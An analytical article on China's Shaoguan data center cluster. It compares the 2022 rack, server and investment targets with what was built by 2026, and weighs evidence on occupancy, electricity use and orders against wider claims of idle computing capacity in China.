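# The Shaoguan data center cluster and the question of its underuse

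## What was planned at Shaoguan, and why there?

Shaoguan is a city in the hilly north of Guangdong, a province on China's southern coast. Its economy used to depend on metals and heavy industry. In February 2022 China's central government chose it as the site of the data center cluster for the Greater Bay Area, which covers Hong Kong, Macau and nine Guangdong cities, including Guangzhou and Shenzhen, the province's largest. Shaoguan lies just outside that area. Chinese planners use "cluster" to mean a defined zone where companies are to concentrate large data centers. They intended this one to hold 500,000 racks (the cabinets that hold servers) and 5 million servers by 2025. In September 2026 a city official put the number of finished racks at 170,000, according to *算力赋能 文旅增色 韶关绘就粤北高质量发展新图景*, a report by 胡 and 李 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

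### Eastern Data, Western Computing

The choice of Shaoguan was part of Eastern Data, Western Computing, a national plan to guide data center construction. Much of the demand for computing comes from the rich coastal cities, where land and energy are scarce, while the inland west has surplus renewable power. When the plan was new, the news site 环球网 quoted Pan Yue, a finance professor at Xiamen University, on the imbalance it was meant to correct, with users competing for capacity in the east and nobody using it in the west. 中国日报网's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022) reported that in February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planner, and three other central bodies approved eight hubs, the regions meant for large data centers, and ten clusters within them.

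The 2021 national plan *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* divides work between the hubs. Four hubs (Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia) have plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate. Their clusters were to give priority to work that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. The other four (Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing) have the users, so work that needs a quick response belongs there, such as video calls, telemedicine, financial services and running trained AI models.

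The planners set a limit for this kind of work on latency, the delay before data sent over a network arrives. Latency between a cluster and its users should in principle stay within 20 milliseconds, one way and end to end. Smaller data centers inside the cities were to handle the applications most sensitive to delay, such as high-frequency trading and connected cars, within 10 milliseconds.

So Shaoguan belongs to the eastern side of the scheme, despite what the scheme's name suggests. According to China Daily (2022), data centers in the richer regions would gradually move out of the metropolises but stay within reach of their users. In Guangdong, the cluster would take real-time work from Guangzhou and Shenzhen, a couple of hundred kilometers to the south, while "warm" and "cold" work, which users need less often or less quickly, would go to the west. 孟 (2022), in *2025年韶关“东数西算”集群 将实现“全绿电”*,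 adds that the province's large data centers, those with more than 3,000 racks, were to be concentrated in Shaoguan.

The 2021 plan allowed up to two clusters in a hub that crosses provincial or similar borders. The Greater Bay Area got one, so Shaoguan had no rival cluster in its hub. It still had to compete with Shenzhen, whose government set a 2025 target of 500,000 standard racks, the same number as Shaoguan's, in its *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*. Guangzhou's government was more accommodating, at least on paper. Its draft *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）* would keep some data centers in the city for work that needs a delay under 10 milliseconds and truly has to stay local. The same draft calls for a delay of at most 3 milliseconds to Shaoguan. If the connection is that good, latency alone gives few customers a reason to stay in Guangzhou, and what stays depends mostly on which work counts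 as truly having to stay local.

### The case for the site

Weather was one of the earliest arguments for Shaoguan. Zheng Jinyuan, a member of the provincial legislature, said in February 2022 that the city had the lowest average annual temperature in Guangdong and a smaller chance of typhoons (Qu, *Guangdong’s Shaoguan city holds first conference for China’s big data integration*). A cool site saves electricity because servers turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, which the operator must remove. Engineers measure the overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity the whole data center uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Most of the first projects at Shaoguan had a promised PUE below 1.25, meaning less than one extra kilowatt-hour for every four that reach the computing equipment. Shaoguan is warmer than Inner Mongolia but cooler than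 Guangzhou and Shenzhen, which were the relevant alternatives for real-time work.

Power supply was a stronger point. 孟 reported in May 2022 that Shaoguan had about 4 gigawatts of thermal power plants, 2 gigawatts of hydropower, and about 1 gigawatt of solar, wind and biomass. Much of the hydropower came from more than 1,860 small stations. The grid company planned two 500-kilovolt stations to collect new renewable power and five 220-kilovolt substations. A tenant (a company that rents racks or computing capacity in a data center) would notice the price first. Xie Jinbao, deputy head of the city's development and reform bureau, says electricity costs 0.11 yuan per kilowatt-hour less in Shaoguan than in the Pearl River Delta, the built-up area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and makes up roughly 60% of a data center's operating costs. Both figures come from *新华语典·“典”亮岭南｜算力狂飙！“算电协同”这本账，韶关怎么算？*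 (2026), an article that 新华网, Xinhua's website, produced with the help of an AI tool.

Xie multiplied the 0.11 yuan by 24 hours, 365 days and 60,000 servers to get a saving in the hundreds of millions of yuan. The printed calculation omits the power that each server draws. If the 0.11 yuan is right, the saving at one kilowatt per server is about 58 million yuan a year. It passes 100 million only if the average server draws more than about 1.7 kilowatts, which is plausible for machines built for AI but far too much for the ordinary servers that the planners had in mind in 2022.

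The evidence on land is weaker. Scarce land in the coastal cities was one reason for the national plan, and a plot in northern Guangdong presumably costs less than one in Shenzhen. Shaoguan's officials still advertise ample reserves of industrial land, as 胡 and 李 (2026) report in *抢抓数字经济机遇 韶关在穗推介大数据全产业链机遇*, though without a price to compare.

Shaoguan's distance from its users also matters because it adds delay. Chen Shaorong, the city's Communist Party chief, put the latency at 1.3 milliseconds to Guangzhou and 1.66 to Shenzhen, and said this met the needs of the vast majority of computing business in the Greater Bay Area, according to the undated news report *Shaoguan launches multiple data infrastructure projects*. Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass fiber in a millisecond, so 1.3 milliseconds corresponds to about 260 kilometers of cable. That is plausible for a city roughly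 190 kilometers from Guangzhou in a straight line, but the figure includes little beyond the light's travel time. 胡 and 李 say in their September report that the figures are one-way delays on the backbone network, the trunk lines between cities. A user's request must also cross local networks at both ends and come back, so the delay a user notices is longer. Even so, the national limit of 20 milliseconds leaves a wide margin, and I see no reason in these figures why Shaoguan could not do the work assigned to it.

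Shaoguan's economic decline also gave the city its own reason to aim high. It was once a major industrial center in southern China, but its economy has slipped from sixth place in Guangdong at its peak to fifteenth, with an output of 170.5 billion yuan in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *AI的风吹向粤北 大湾区唯一集群如何“织网”｜“逐鹿算网”实地调研韶关篇* (2026).

### The 2025 targets

孟 gives the most careful statement of the targets: 500,000 standard racks, 5 million servers, and investment of more than 50 billion yuan, excluding servers and software. The investment was to pay for buildings, power supply and cooling. Other accounts from 2022 give the 50 billion without the exclusion, so a reader could easily conclude that it covered the servers as well.

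A standard rack is a unit of electrical capacity, usually 2.5 kilowatts, and need not match a physical cabinet. Seetao's *Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area integrated data center project starts* (2022) describes one company's plan for about 6,000 cabinets of 8.8 kilowatts each. Their combined 52,800 kilowatts equals about 21,000 standard racks, which the company rounded to 20,000. A single AI cabinet that draws 40 kilowatts counts as 16 standard racks.

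With that unit the targets turn into quantities that are easier to judge:

- 500,000 racks at 2.5 kilowatts come to 1.25 gigawatts.
- 5 million servers in 500,000 racks make ten servers per rack, which leaves each server 250 watts.
- 50 billion yuan over 500,000 racks is about 100,000 yuan per rack.

Equipment drawing 1.25 gigawatts around the clock would use about 11 billion kilowatt-hours a year, compared with the 16.7 billion that all of Shaoguan used in 2021. The grid company expected local clean energy to roughly cover the cluster's needs by 2025. To do so at full load, the 3 gigawatts of clean plants that existed in 2022 would have had to average over 40% of their capacity and supply no one else. Meeting that expectation therefore depended on new wind and solar plants, or on the cluster running well below its design load. Its peak load in 2026 was about 100 megawatts, according to 新华网.

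The target was large. China had about 5 million standard racks around the launch of the national plan, according to 环球网, and Shaoguan, a city of modest means, was to add a tenth of that number in under four years. But the ratios behind such targets are rough. Chenzhou, just across the provincial border in Hunan, planned a data center park with the same 50 billion yuan budget and the same 5 million servers but only 200,000 racks, according to *Lake water tames data center heat* (Li and He, 2026). That works out at 25 servers and 250,000 yuan per rack, two and a half times Shaoguan's ratios. The difference suggests that nobody had derived the numbers from a forecast of what customers would install. Of Shaoguan's three targets, the rack count is the most useful for measuring progress, because officials have continued to report it.

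### Pledges and first projects

Promotion began almost at once. From May 28 to 30, 2022, Shaoguan hosted the first Greater Bay Area computing industry conference, where the speakers included Harry Shum, formerly Microsoft's head of AI research. Fanny (2022) reports in *Shaoguan data center cluster to bolster the development of digital industry* that companies including Huawei, Tencent and Inspur, a server maker, signed 30 major projects there with a total investment of about 120 billion yuan. Seetao reports that 31 companies intended to invest more than 220 billion yuan, which exceeds the city's 2025 GDP.

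Neither sum is money spent. An intention commits a company to very little, and a signed project is an agreement to invest over several years, which either side may shrink, delay or drop. Construction is better evidence. On August 1, 2022, work started on the first five projects, whose details Seetao lists:

| Project | Planned investment (billion yuan) | Planned standard racks |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 3.2 | 50,400 (36,000 by 2025) |
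| China Mobile | over 5.6 | 32,000 by 2025 |
| China Unicom, first phase | about 4.8 | 28,800 by 2025 |
| Guangdong Radio and Television Network | about 4.9 | about 20,000 in the first phase |
| Zhonghanyun | about 2.975 | about 38,000 |
| Sum | about 21.5 | about 169,000 |

Together, the five projects account for less than a fifth of the signed total and less than a tenth of the stated intentions. Even the 21.5 billion yuan is a budget that the companies had barely begun to spend. If all five had been finished in full and on time, Shaoguan would have had about a third of its planned 500,000 racks. The other 330,000 had to come from projects that had not yet broken ground, with three years and five months left.

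Later totals give reason to treat the 2022 pledges with caution. 胡 and 李 report from the November 2026 investment fair that, after four years of recruiting investors, officials counted 26 signed computing projects worth 111.6 billion yuan. This is slightly less than the sum announced at a single conference in 2022. Some early projects may have fallen through, or the conference total may have included factories and services that the later count leaves out, since the conference also attracted 13 manufacturers. In either case, it would be a mistake to add the totals together or to assume that the later ones include everything in the first.

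### What "underused" can mean

Calling a data center cluster underused can mean that the builders installed fewer racks than planned, that the racks stand empty, or that tenants have filled them with servers that do little work.

The first is measured by comparing the number of racks with the plan. For the second, Chinese officials use rack occupancy (上架率), which a Beijing city government glossary (北京市政府, *名词解释*) defines as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. The third is measured by server utilization, the share of the installed machines' computing capacity that is in use. Officials treat the last two separately. In a 2024 national plan (中国政府网, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*), they set a goal of at least 60% overall rack occupancy by the end of 2025. They also asked the hubs to use their computing resources at a rate well above the national average, but didn't give a number.

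The 80% utilization target for Shaoguan probably meant that at least four racks in five should be in use. Fanny's account of the targets has 5 million servers "with a utilization rate of no less than 80%", a translation that could be misread as server utilization. But the Beijing glossary lists "data center utilization rate" as another name for rack occupancy, and it would be extraordinary to require millions of servers to work at 80% of capacity.

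A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a city plans 500,000 racks and builds 100,000, or 20% of its target. Tenants occupy 60% of the built racks, enough to meet the national goal of 2024, and the servers inside run at 30% of their capacity. If every rack can hold the same amount of computing, the city is using 18% of its built capacity (0.6 times 0.3) and 3.6% of the capacity it planned.

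Who bears the loss also depends on whether a rack is unbuilt, empty, or rented but idle. An unbuilt rack costs little beyond the land and roads prepared for it. An empty rack ties up about 100,000 yuan of the owner's money, by Shaoguan's planning figures, and earns no rent. When servers sit idle in a rented rack, the owner still gets paid, and the tenant bears the cost of machines that lose value every year. A data center's age matters as well, because a new building starts out empty and fills over months or years. The 2024 plan makes some allowance for this. Under the plan, local governments should in principle not plan further clusters or large data centers where occupancy is below 50%, but the test applies to data centers that have been running for at least a year.

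## How much has been built, and is it being used?

By September 2026, Shaoguan had built 34% of the racks it had planned to have by the end of 2025. There is no known published occupancy rate for the cluster, so estimates of how many racks are in use have to rely on its contracts, its electricity consumption and the little that its operators have told reporters about tenants.

### Racks, projects and money

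Chen Shaorong, the party chief, was already using the figure of 170,000 racks on July 9 and said another 150,000 were under construction, China News Service (2026) reported in *大湾区首个昇腾万卡智算集群在广东韶关上线*. Xie Jinbao of the development and reform bureau repeated the 170,000 figure in September, when he told 胡 and 李 that the city would have 300,000 racks by the end of 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. To meet the 2026 target, the city would have to add 130,000 racks in three and a half months, after taking four years to build the first 170,000.

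It may be possible, since Xie says a data center now takes only eight to ten months from acquiring the land to being ready for use. But some of the work will probably slip into 2027. According to the account on 东方财富网, workers were still installing power and cooling equipment in three of China Unicom's buildings when 付静, a reporter for the financial news service 财联社, visited in August. The company planned to hand the buildings over between the end of 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Even 300,000 racks would be only 60% of the 2025 target, and they would come a year late.

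Of the 23 projects under contract in August, six were in operation: those of the three big state telecom companies, plus 中电鹰硕, 北江智算 and the first phase of 华韶. So three of the five projects that broke ground in August 2022 are running, at least in part. The other two, by Guangdong Radio and Television Network and Zhonghanyun, do not appear on Xie's list under those names. Their owners may have renamed, delayed or dropped them. Xie gave only a combined rack total for the six sites, so it is unclear how many of its planned 50,400 racks China Telecom has finished, or how many of its planned 32,000 China Mobile has.

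Officials call the total 承载能力, or carrying capacity, which suggests that it measures what the buildings can power and cool. A hall that could support 10,000 standard racks may count as 10,000 before it contains any servers.

The published investment totals are for planned spending. The city counted more than 97 billion yuan for 20 projects in June 2026 and 111.6 billion for 23 in August. In November 胡 and 李 reported the same 111.6 billion for 26 projects, which suggests the total had not been updated to include the three new ones. Actual spending is probably much lower. At the 2022 planning ratio of about 100,000 yuan per rack, 170,000 racks would have cost about 17 billion yuan without servers. As a rough guide to server costs, one AI cluster that opened in July has a budget of 5.5 billion yuan for 9,000 petaflops (a petaflops is a quadrillion calculations per second). At that price, the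 45,000 petaflops in place by September would have cost roughly 27 billion. Together the two estimates are well under half of the planned 111.6 billion.

The city missed its first target, but at the November investment fair Chen spoke of 1.69 million planned racks, more than three times the number due in 2025.

### The chips and their owners

Most of the recent growth is in AI computing. Xie put the installed amount at more than 45,000 petaflops in September, nine times the 2025 figure, which implies about 5,000 in 2025. *韶关上架智能算力达5.1万P，建成6个万卡集群* (吴, 2026) gives 51,000 for late October. "Installed" again translates 上架, literally "put on the rack", so these totals can include idle machines. They are also given without a numerical precision, which matters because the same chip performs far more calculations per second with short, imprecise numbers than with long ones.

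In April 2026, Alibaba and China Telecom launched the installation that drew the most foreign attention, a cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips, which are AI processors from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Quartz reports that the companies expect to expand it to 100,000 chips, though w.media's *Alibaba launches AI data center in China using domestically developed chips* (2026) says only that this will happen "eventually". Macao News' *China Telecom and Alibaba launch major AI data centre in Guangdong* (2026) confirms that China Telecom owns and operates the facility. Customers, including small and medium-sized businesses, rent computing power on China Telecom's platform by the hour or by chip usage.

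Alibaba's name is on the cluster because it made the chips. If China Telecom bought them outright, Alibaba gets paid whether or not anyone rents the capacity. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it could also be a customer, but its role as chip supplier isn't evidence that it is one. w.media reports that the cluster is already in use in healthcare and manufacturing, but it doesn't name any users or say how much capacity they use.

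China Telecom also had reasons to buy that had little to do with demand from tenants. According to Quartz, Beijing has barred foreign AI chips from data center projects with any state funding and has told Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia, the American market leader. A state-owned company that installs 10,000 Chinese chips helps create a market for them, so the purchase is weak evidence of demand in Shaoguan.

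Much the same applies to the 5.5 billion yuan cluster that opened in July, which uses 11,520 of Huawei's Ascend chips. 唐 (2026) specifies in *大湾区首个“国芯训国模”万卡智算集群韶关上线* that its 9,000 petaflops are at 16-bit precision. Its main task is to train a Chinese model with trillions of parameters on entirely Chinese hardware, and to solve the problems that have made this difficult, such as missing software components and unstable training runs. It may therefore run day and night without a paying tenant, or sit idle for weeks while engineers fix the software, and neither would be much evidence about the market for the other racks.

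### The June 2026 claims

On June 12, 2026, the day of Shaoguan's fifth computing conference, PR Newswire distributed Yangcheng Evening News' *Hong Kong's computing 'guardian' Shaoguan extends data services to global markets* (2026) to readers abroad as a press release. The report gives Shaoguan 20 large projects, total investment of more than 97 billion yuan, 30,000 petaflops of installed capacity and signed orders at 60 times the level of a year earlier. 林 (2026), who covered the conference for the business news outlet 第一财经 in *抢滩算力，近千亿投资流向粤北山城*, gives the same project count and investment total. This does little to confirm the figures, because both accounts probably rely on what officials announced at the conference.

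The sixtyfold growth comes without a starting figure. Orders that rise from 1 megawatt to 60 have grown sixtyfold, and so have orders that rise from 50 megawatts to 3,000. Later statements fill the gap:

| Date in 2026 | Projects under contract | Planned investment (billion yuan) | Petaflops installed | Signed orders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | 20 | over 97 | 30,000 | 60 times a year earlier | Yangcheng Evening News |
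| July 9 | – | – | 40,000 | – | China News Service |
| August 3 | 23 | over 111.6 | – | 3.1 GW, 62 times | 东方财富网 |
| September 16 | – | 110 | over 45,000 | 3.2 GW, 64 times | 胡 and 李 |
| October 25 | – | – | 51,000 | – | 吴 |
| November 3 | 26 | 111.6 | – | 3.5 GW | 胡 and 李 |

Dividing 3.1 gigawatts by 62, or 3.2 by 64, gives a base of 50 megawatts. That is enough for about 20,000 standard racks, which is very low for such an ambitious cluster. A single contract can be that large. According to an undated headline on 证券时报网, Shaoguan is pressing China Unicom and Tencent to sign soon for another 50 megawatts. The August figure was for contracts won in tenders (中标) and the September figure was for signed orders, but both imply the same base, so officials seem to treat them as one series.

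Even with the base known, the orders can't be used to calculate an occupancy rate, because most of them must be for unfinished buildings, and such orders don't count toward occupancy. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the 3.5 gigawatts ordered would fill 1.4 million racks, about eight times as many as Shaoguan has. If the 3.5 gigawatts include cooling, the number is nearer 1.1 million.

If the reported orders are firm, Shaoguan has plenty of tenants and too few buildings. That would be a remarkable change from mid-2025, when the cluster had 50 megawatts of orders. It may be true, since demand for AI computing has grown quickly, but none of these accounts includes the contract terms. A contract with a large deposit and a fixed delivery date is much stronger evidence of demand than one the customer can postpone.

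Customers will also have to supply their own servers. 林 reports that the orders signed by June should lead to purchases of more than 50 billion yuan of electrical and mechanical equipment and 500 billion yuan of servers. The server total is nearly three times Shaoguan's annual output, and the 97 billion yuan of planned investment can't include it. Tenants that can't pay for servers or get the chips will leave their racks empty, even if they have signed orders.

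One of the forecasts in the June press release was that installed capacity would pass 110,000 petaflops by the end of 2026. That now looks unlikely, because capacity would have to more than double from its October level in under ten weeks.

### Tenants

The only letting figures for any part of the cluster come from 付静's visit to China Unicom's site. The company had let or sold more than 60% of the site's one building for small and medium-sized customers. Four other buildings, which China Unicom is fitting out for large internet and AI companies, were fully under contract.

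These numbers are encouraging, but they come from the landlord and cover only one site. They also measure how much space has been rented, not how many racks are in use. China Unicom planned to hand over the four custom buildings between the third quarter of 2026 and early 2027, so in August they could have been fully rented and still have held no customer servers. In the shared building, some tenants may not yet have filled the racks they rented.

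付静 gives only a description of the rest of the cluster. Large cloud companies such as Tencent and Alibaba use a fairly high share of the racks they keep for themselves and add servers as needed, while telecom companies and independent operators serve smaller customers. This fits the contracts at China Unicom, where large customers took whole buildings and the shared building filled more slowly. If Shaoguan has a problem with empty racks, it is more likely in the space for smaller customers.

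Subsidies support some of the demand. 劳玉婷, deputy general manager of the company that runs the 华韶 data center, says that Shaoguan has the lowest industrial electricity price in Guangdong and that computing vouchers bring a user's costs roughly level with those in western China. The vouchers may well fill racks, but they make it harder to tell how many tenants would stay at full price.

Officials are also looking for customers outside the mainland. In January 2026 Shaoguan won approval for a national pilot in 来数加工, the processing of data from abroad. Clients in Hong Kong, Macau or abroad send data to a data center in Shaoguan, which processes it and returns the results through the same channel. No other cluster in the national plan has this permission. China Unicom has set up physically separate machine rooms and a dedicated connection, and has completed a test with medical data from Hong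 Kong, according to 林.

The commercial case for serving Hong Kong and Macau from Shaoguan is fairly strong. Electricity in Shaoguan costs more than in the western clusters, which limits the city's appeal to customers elsewhere in China who can tolerate delay, but 林 puts the cost at a quarter of that in Hong Kong and Macau. The one-way network delay to Hong Kong is at most 3 milliseconds. 何智坚, an executive at Shaoguan's data industry investment company, told 胡 and 李 that several Hong Kong and Macau companies already use computing power in Shaoguan, but he didn't name them or say how much they use. The pilot is also weak evidence of how heavily the existing racks are used, because a city could want foreign customers whether its data centers were empty or full.

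### Electricity as indirect evidence

Electricity use is harder to exaggerate than orders because machines draw power only when they are running. The cluster used 250 million kilowatt-hours from January to July 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 新华网. Demand averaged about 49 megawatts over those seven months and peaked at about 100.

At 2.5 kilowatts each, the 170,000 built racks could in principle draw 425 megawatts for computing equipment alone. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of the peak load (a PUE of 1.25), the servers were drawing about 80 megawatts, or 19% of what the racks can supply.

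The share of racks in use could be higher than 19%, because tenants usually reserve more power than they draw, and a rack of lightly loaded equipment counts as occupied. If half of the 170,000 racks were in use, the average occupied rack would be drawing about 0.94 kilowatts at the peak, or 38% of its rating. That is plausible for storage or ordinary business servers, but less so for AI machines, which draw a lot of power when running.

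The installed AI chips could be working fairly hard despite the low load, because much of the space around them has yet to be equipped. The Ascend cluster gets 9,000 petaflops from 11,520 chips, and at that ratio 45,000 petaflops would take about 58,000 chips. If each needed one kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling, they would account for 58 of the 100 megawatts. The average of 49 megawatts is a poorer guide than the peak, because the operators installed most of the chips during the period it covers.

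新华网 also gives the peak load as 7.7% of the capacity of the substations that serve the cluster. This figure measures how much of the grid's capacity is used, and the power company deliberately built that grid ahead of demand, so it isn't an occupancy rate. The article offers it as proof that electricity won't run short.

The electricity figures make it unlikely that tenants had filled most of the 170,000 racks with working AI equipment by the summer of 2026, but they don't show whether occupancy was 30% or 60%. The figures may look very different within a year if even part of the 3.5 gigawatts arrives.

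### Reports of underuse and the 50% rule

No known press report or audit says that Shaoguan's data centers are empty. Coverage of idle data centers in China as a whole could easily be misapplied to the city. *Tech war* (Pan 2024), an article in the South China Morning Post (SCMP), describes a glut of AI data centers, but its examples are from Harbin and Jixi, in the far northeast, and it does not mention Shaoguan. Helen Fang, an HSBC analyst, told Pan that the idle centers tend to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Shaoguan fits that description poorly, since its sites are large and a fast network connects them to Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Qu's 2022 SCMP article on Shaoguan covered the city's ambitions. The lack of reports of empty data centers does not prove that Shaoguan's are full, and a provincial audit or local newspaper may still contain an occupancy figure.

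The 50% rule in the 2024 national plan offers another possible test. A city that falls short should in principle get no new large data centers, yet Shaoguan keeps getting them. In March 2026, for example, the city's Qujiang district registered a second phase for the data center company GDS, with an investment of 1.85 billion yuan, according to Blackridge Research's *China's Data Center Industry*. These new projects may mean that Shaoguan is above 50%, but they don't prove it.

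The inference is weak, because the building would probably have continued either way. The words "in principle" allow for exceptions, and a national cluster is an obvious candidate. Under the same paragraph of the plan, companies are to put new large data centers in the national clusters first, which officials can cite to justify approving a project in Shaoguan. Some of the buildings now going up may also belong to projects approved before July 2024.

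The wording is also unclear about whether the 50% applies to all data centers in the city or only to those that have run for a year. This could change the result in Shaoguan, since a city that opens large buildings every few months will have a low overall rate of use even if the older ones are full. If all 170,000 racks count, the city needs 85,000 in use to pass.

The plan's 60% goal is for the whole country, so Shaoguan alone can't meet or miss it. China Unicom's shared building is just over 60% leased, but that is no reason to think the whole cluster has reached that level.

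## What does Shaoguan show about surplus computing capacity in China?

Most reports of idle computing capacity in China concern remote sites, but Shaoguan isn't remote. Two other explanations for idle capacity fit it better. Local officials were eager to build, and the first plans, made before AI companies became the most important customers, were for ordinary servers.

Shaoguan is also a small part of the national total, with its 170,000 standard racks making up just over 1%. China had more than 13.73 million in operation at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article on the website of CCPIT, the country's trade promotion council. Even if all of Shaoguan's racks were empty, they would lower the national occupancy rate by only about one percentage point.

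### What the national figures measure

Some of the surplus capacity that critics now blame on the national plan existed in western China before the plan began. In April 2022 China Electronics News (2022) reported that western data centers had filled less than 50% of their racks, although places such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had been building large ones for six or seven years. Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government research body, said that filling vacant racks in central and western China was one of the plan's original aims (杨 and 何 (2022), *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*).

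The lowest national figure is the least relevant to data centers like Shaoguan's. Pan reported in October 2024 that the State Information Center put the use of general-purpose processors (CPUs) in "privately held" servers at less than 5%. The figure comes from a study of public cloud services, so the term probably means servers that companies own and run for themselves. A company that buys enough servers for its busiest hour leaves them mostly idle for the rest of the day. The figure doesn't cover empty racks or AI chips.

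In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that up to 80% of newly built capacity was unused, crediting Chinese news outlets, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). The 80% is an upper limit, and "unused" could refer to empty buildings or to installed chips without customers. Hundreds of new centers were about to open just as their expected customers gave up. Many owners had planned to rent out chips for training AI models, but of the more than 140 companies that registered in 2024 to build large models, only about 10% were still active at the end of the year.

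*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a July 2026 article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a report by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily on a single AI data center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. Less than half of its rack space was in use, and the installed servers ran at under 30% utilization. If all the racks are alike, less than 15% of the center's capacity was doing work. The center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

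Four unnamed sources told Reuters in July 2025 that utilization was around 20 to 30% (Malay Mail, 2025). *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, gives the same range as the low end for some western sites. It cites no source for the range but links to the Reuters report elsewhere, so it may be repeating Reuters rather than confirming it. It also compares the range with the national goal of 60%, which is for rack occupancy.

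Even for AI chips alone, utilization has more than one meaning. Engineers often define it as the calculations a chip performs during training as a share of its theoretical maximum. By that measure, 40 to 50% is a good result, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. A cluster that trains models day and night could therefore have a utilization of 30%. But if 30% is the share of time the chips are in use, they sit idle for about 17 hours a day.

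Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they measure different things (processor activity, unsold capacity and filled racks) at scales from one site to the whole country. They also can't substitute for a Shaoguan figure, because most describe 2024 or the first half of 2025, before operators installed roughly nine-tenths of Shaoguan's AI capacity.

### Testing the causes on Shaoguan

Distance is a common explanation for idle data centers. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that many sites in the remote west still missed the plan's 20-millisecond latency limit. The problem grew as demand shifted from training models to running them (inference), which often needs a quick response. Remote sites also struggle to hire. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry report that found that 87.5% of China's data center workers were in the north, east and south.

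Little of this applies to Shaoguan, whose network delay to the Greater Bay Area's main cities is at most about 3 milliseconds. A remote location doesn't always leave a center empty, either. CAICT reports that an AI center in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, was more than 80% full within three months of opening. But CAICT chose Lichuan as a success story, so it is no more typical than the western center with the empty racks.

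Local officials' incentives are a better explanation. A data center adds to a city's investment and GDP during construction, and the official who promoted it may have moved on before anyone checks how many tenants it has. The Strategist cites Shaanxi, a province outside the eight hubs, which built 22 large data centers as its officials tried to win hub status. According to Pan, Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center warned in 2024 that many local governments were building to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of demand. Shaoguan's officials had a declining economy to revive. They set a target without a visible forecast to support it, and after missing it they announced one more than three times as large.

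But companies have to pay for the buildings, and by September 2026 they had finished only a third of the racks planned for 2025. If demand was weak, the delay spared the city a larger surplus. The delay doesn't prove that investors were cautious, though, because the three state telecom companies are among the main builders, and a state-owned company may invest for political as well as commercial reasons.

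Shaoguan also risks having old racks that don't suit new machines. Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 report, in a newspaper under the industry ministry, that some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose computing. Shaoguan's planners expected to install similar equipment in 2022. Even the 8.8-kilowatt cabinets in one of the first projects are low-powered by AI standards. An AI cabinet that draws 40 kilowatts needs the power of almost five of them in one spot, and usually liquid cooling. An owner can spread AI servers over more cabinets, but the fastest links between chips work only over short distances, so this arrangement suits small jobs better than training large models.

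The contracts at China Unicom's site fit this explanation, but one site is weak evidence, and large customers may want a building to themselves for other reasons.

Chinese-made chips are more likely to cause low output than to cause empty racks. Pan reported that many government-backed projects had tacit orders to favor domestic chips, and that hardware from different brands is hard to combine, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Shaoguan's two best-known clusters avoid the worst of that difficulty because one uses only Alibaba's chips and the other only Huawei's.

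Software can waste much of the capacity of chips that are in use, and an occupancy rate does not measure this waste. China Telecom's engineers tuned a Huawei cluster at Shaoguan to run a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and CAICT reports that output per chip rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3.

Other sites in Guangdong could also draw tenants away from Shaoguan, but the one that attracted the most attention in 2026, an island in Dongguan, is probably not a rival. Frank Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, described a 100 billion yuan data and computing park on the island, which belongs to a manufacturing city between Guangzhou and Shenzhen. However, the plan that Dongguan's government (2026) published that July, *东莞市推动AI服务器产业高质量发展实施方案*, reserves about 820 acres of industrial land there mainly for factories that make AI servers and high-end parts. The 100 billion yuan is the total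 investment that the city hopes to reach on the island by 2030. These factories could supply Shaoguan's data centers. The plan also encourages Dongguan's manufacturers to rent computing power, and some of them might rent it in Shaoguan.

A project in Foshan, next to Guangzhou, competes more directly. Oladimeji (2026) reports in *GLP Begins Development Of 200MW Data Center In Foshan, China* that the developer GLP has started building a 200-megawatt campus there for an unnamed internet and cloud company. If all 200 megawatts are for computing equipment, the campus's capacity is equivalent to 80,000 standard racks, almost half of what Shaoguan has built. The province had intended to concentrate data centers with more than 3,000 racks in Shaoguan, but at least one large customer has found a way to locate much closer to Guangzhou. If others follow, Shaoguan will lose some of the advantage it gained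 from being the only cluster in its hub.

### Empty racks during a shortage

The best case against the idea that China's data centers are empty comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities building by building and found that China has over 24 gigawatts of capacity, second only to the United States. Projects with delivery dates would add about 20 gigawatts, and other announced projects about 30 more. ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, occupies roughly a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells the database behind them, but a count of buildings is still much better evidence than four anonymous estimates.

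Everlyn and colleagues nevertheless report high vacancy and fierce price competition between data center landlords, along with a shortage of capacity for AI. They attribute both the vacancy and the shortage to how the industry grew. Chinese landlords built "retail-first", for many customers who each rent a small amount of space, while American landlords had long built large campuses for a few very large tenants.

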